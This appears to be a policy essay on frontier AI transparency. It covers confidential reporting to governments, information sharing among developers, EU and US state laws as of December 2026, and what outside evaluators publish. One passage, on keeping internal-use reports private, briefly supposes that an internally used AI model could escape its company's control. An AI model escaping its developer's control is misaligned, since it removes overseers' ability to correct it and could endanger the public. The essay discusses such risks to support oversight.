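Governments can use information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments about their current and upcoming training runs, including the methods, data and computing power. This would let officials prepare for a model before its release without helping rivals catch up. James and Lawler's model shows that a government may be able to reduce the danger itself without giving developers information they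 could coordinate on.

Kolt and colleagues want the officials who receive such reports to be able to secure, understand and act on them, and to remain independent of the industry. They admit that governments will need time to build these abilities. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing rigorously. Even a capable government may keep quiet about a danger because it doesn't want to hurt a national champion. Publishing a list of the reports it has received, and the reports themselves after a fixed delay, would let outsiders check whether it acted.

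Kolt and colleagues also propose that participating developers share the results of risk assessments, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards with one another. Only developers that contribute would receive anything. Cornand and Heinemann's model suggests why this condition could work, since a developer that lacks information its rivals have does worse than if nobody had it. Kolt and colleagues would also have developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they report in good faith.

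The proposal tries to separate information about dangers from information that would help competitors. An accident report, for example, would describe how somebody misused a model but not how the developer trained it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, because a method for making a model follow instructions can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Developers could remove their names from some reports to protect their reputations, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals may often guess who wrote one.

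Sharing results among developers helps the public least if only the companies see them. Kolt and colleagues partly address this by proposing that independent experts from universities and civil society receive the same safety information as developers and advise the government. These experts could notice when the whole industry ignores a danger. But they would have to keep most of what they learn secret, so the public would have to trust them as well.

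### What the law requires

Existing laws combine these arrangements. They require developers to publish their general safety policies and some information about each new model, but let them privately report accidents and risks from unreleased models. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

| Place | What developers must publish | What they only report to officials | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
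| European Union | A summary of training data | Serious incidents, and test results on request | In force |
| California | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
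| Illinois | Similar to California | Similar to California, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European Union relies most on confidential reports. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks, but not to publish the results. Developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also send the EU's AI Office a full safety report on each of these models, and publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

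California's law, SB 53, makes more information public. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state some power to check it. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

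New York modelled its final law, the RAISE Act, closely on California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that a developer must put its transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The public then has the information by the time they can use the model, but rivals usually won't see it much earlier. The race models suggest that this is less risky than publishing results while the developer is still testing.

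National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the law's other duties. The strictest apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish any important change to their safety framework, and the reason for it, within 30 days. They can redact some passages but must keep the full text for five years. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer has 24 hours to alert the relevant authorities. The state can fine large developers for misleading statements or for breaking their own framework, which makes their published claims somewhat more believable, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

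Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This does not let them see what developers have sent the state.

California and New York both keep reports about internal use private. The race models offer some support for this, since rivals are most likely to learn something new from results for unreleased models. But a model that a company uses only internally may also endanger the public, for example if it escapes the company's control, and outsiders have almost no other way to learn about it. Publishing a delayed or anonymous summary would be a compromise. SB 53 already provides for yearly public reports that combine incident information without identifying the companies.

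The rules changed little between October and December 2026, but states prepared to enforce them. New York opened a registration portal for large developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently and help review developers' safety frameworks. On 18 November, California officials published non-binding recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

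Federal safeguards remained mostly voluntary. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed mandatory audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none of these bills had become law (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave them a mandate to act on AI, but say it is unclear what they will do and that states may move faster.

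### What evaluators publish and withhold

Outside evaluators have no common rule for what to publish, so their practices differ. AISI's Zero Energy report named the models and disclosed weaknesses in the set-up, so readers could judge the result and rivals could see how OpenAI's models had done.

In May 2024, AISI also published test results for five models that it identified only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Withholding the names is a useful compromise when the aim is to tell everyone what current models can do without revealing who is ahead. It is less useful to a customer choosing between the models, and it puts no pressure on the developer with the worst result.

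The Future of Life Institute names and ranks every company it assesses but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Reviewers may be more willing to criticise a powerful company if it can't see which grades they gave. The institute could still show how much they disagreed by publishing the range of grades in each area without names.

Evaluators that get access to confidential information have less freedom in what they publish. METR could work inside four developers only because the companies let it in, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse access next time. This gives the evaluator a reason to soften its report. The two could agree beforehand that the company may remove trade secrets and security details but not conclusions, and that the evaluator will mark each removal so that readers at least know where information is missing.
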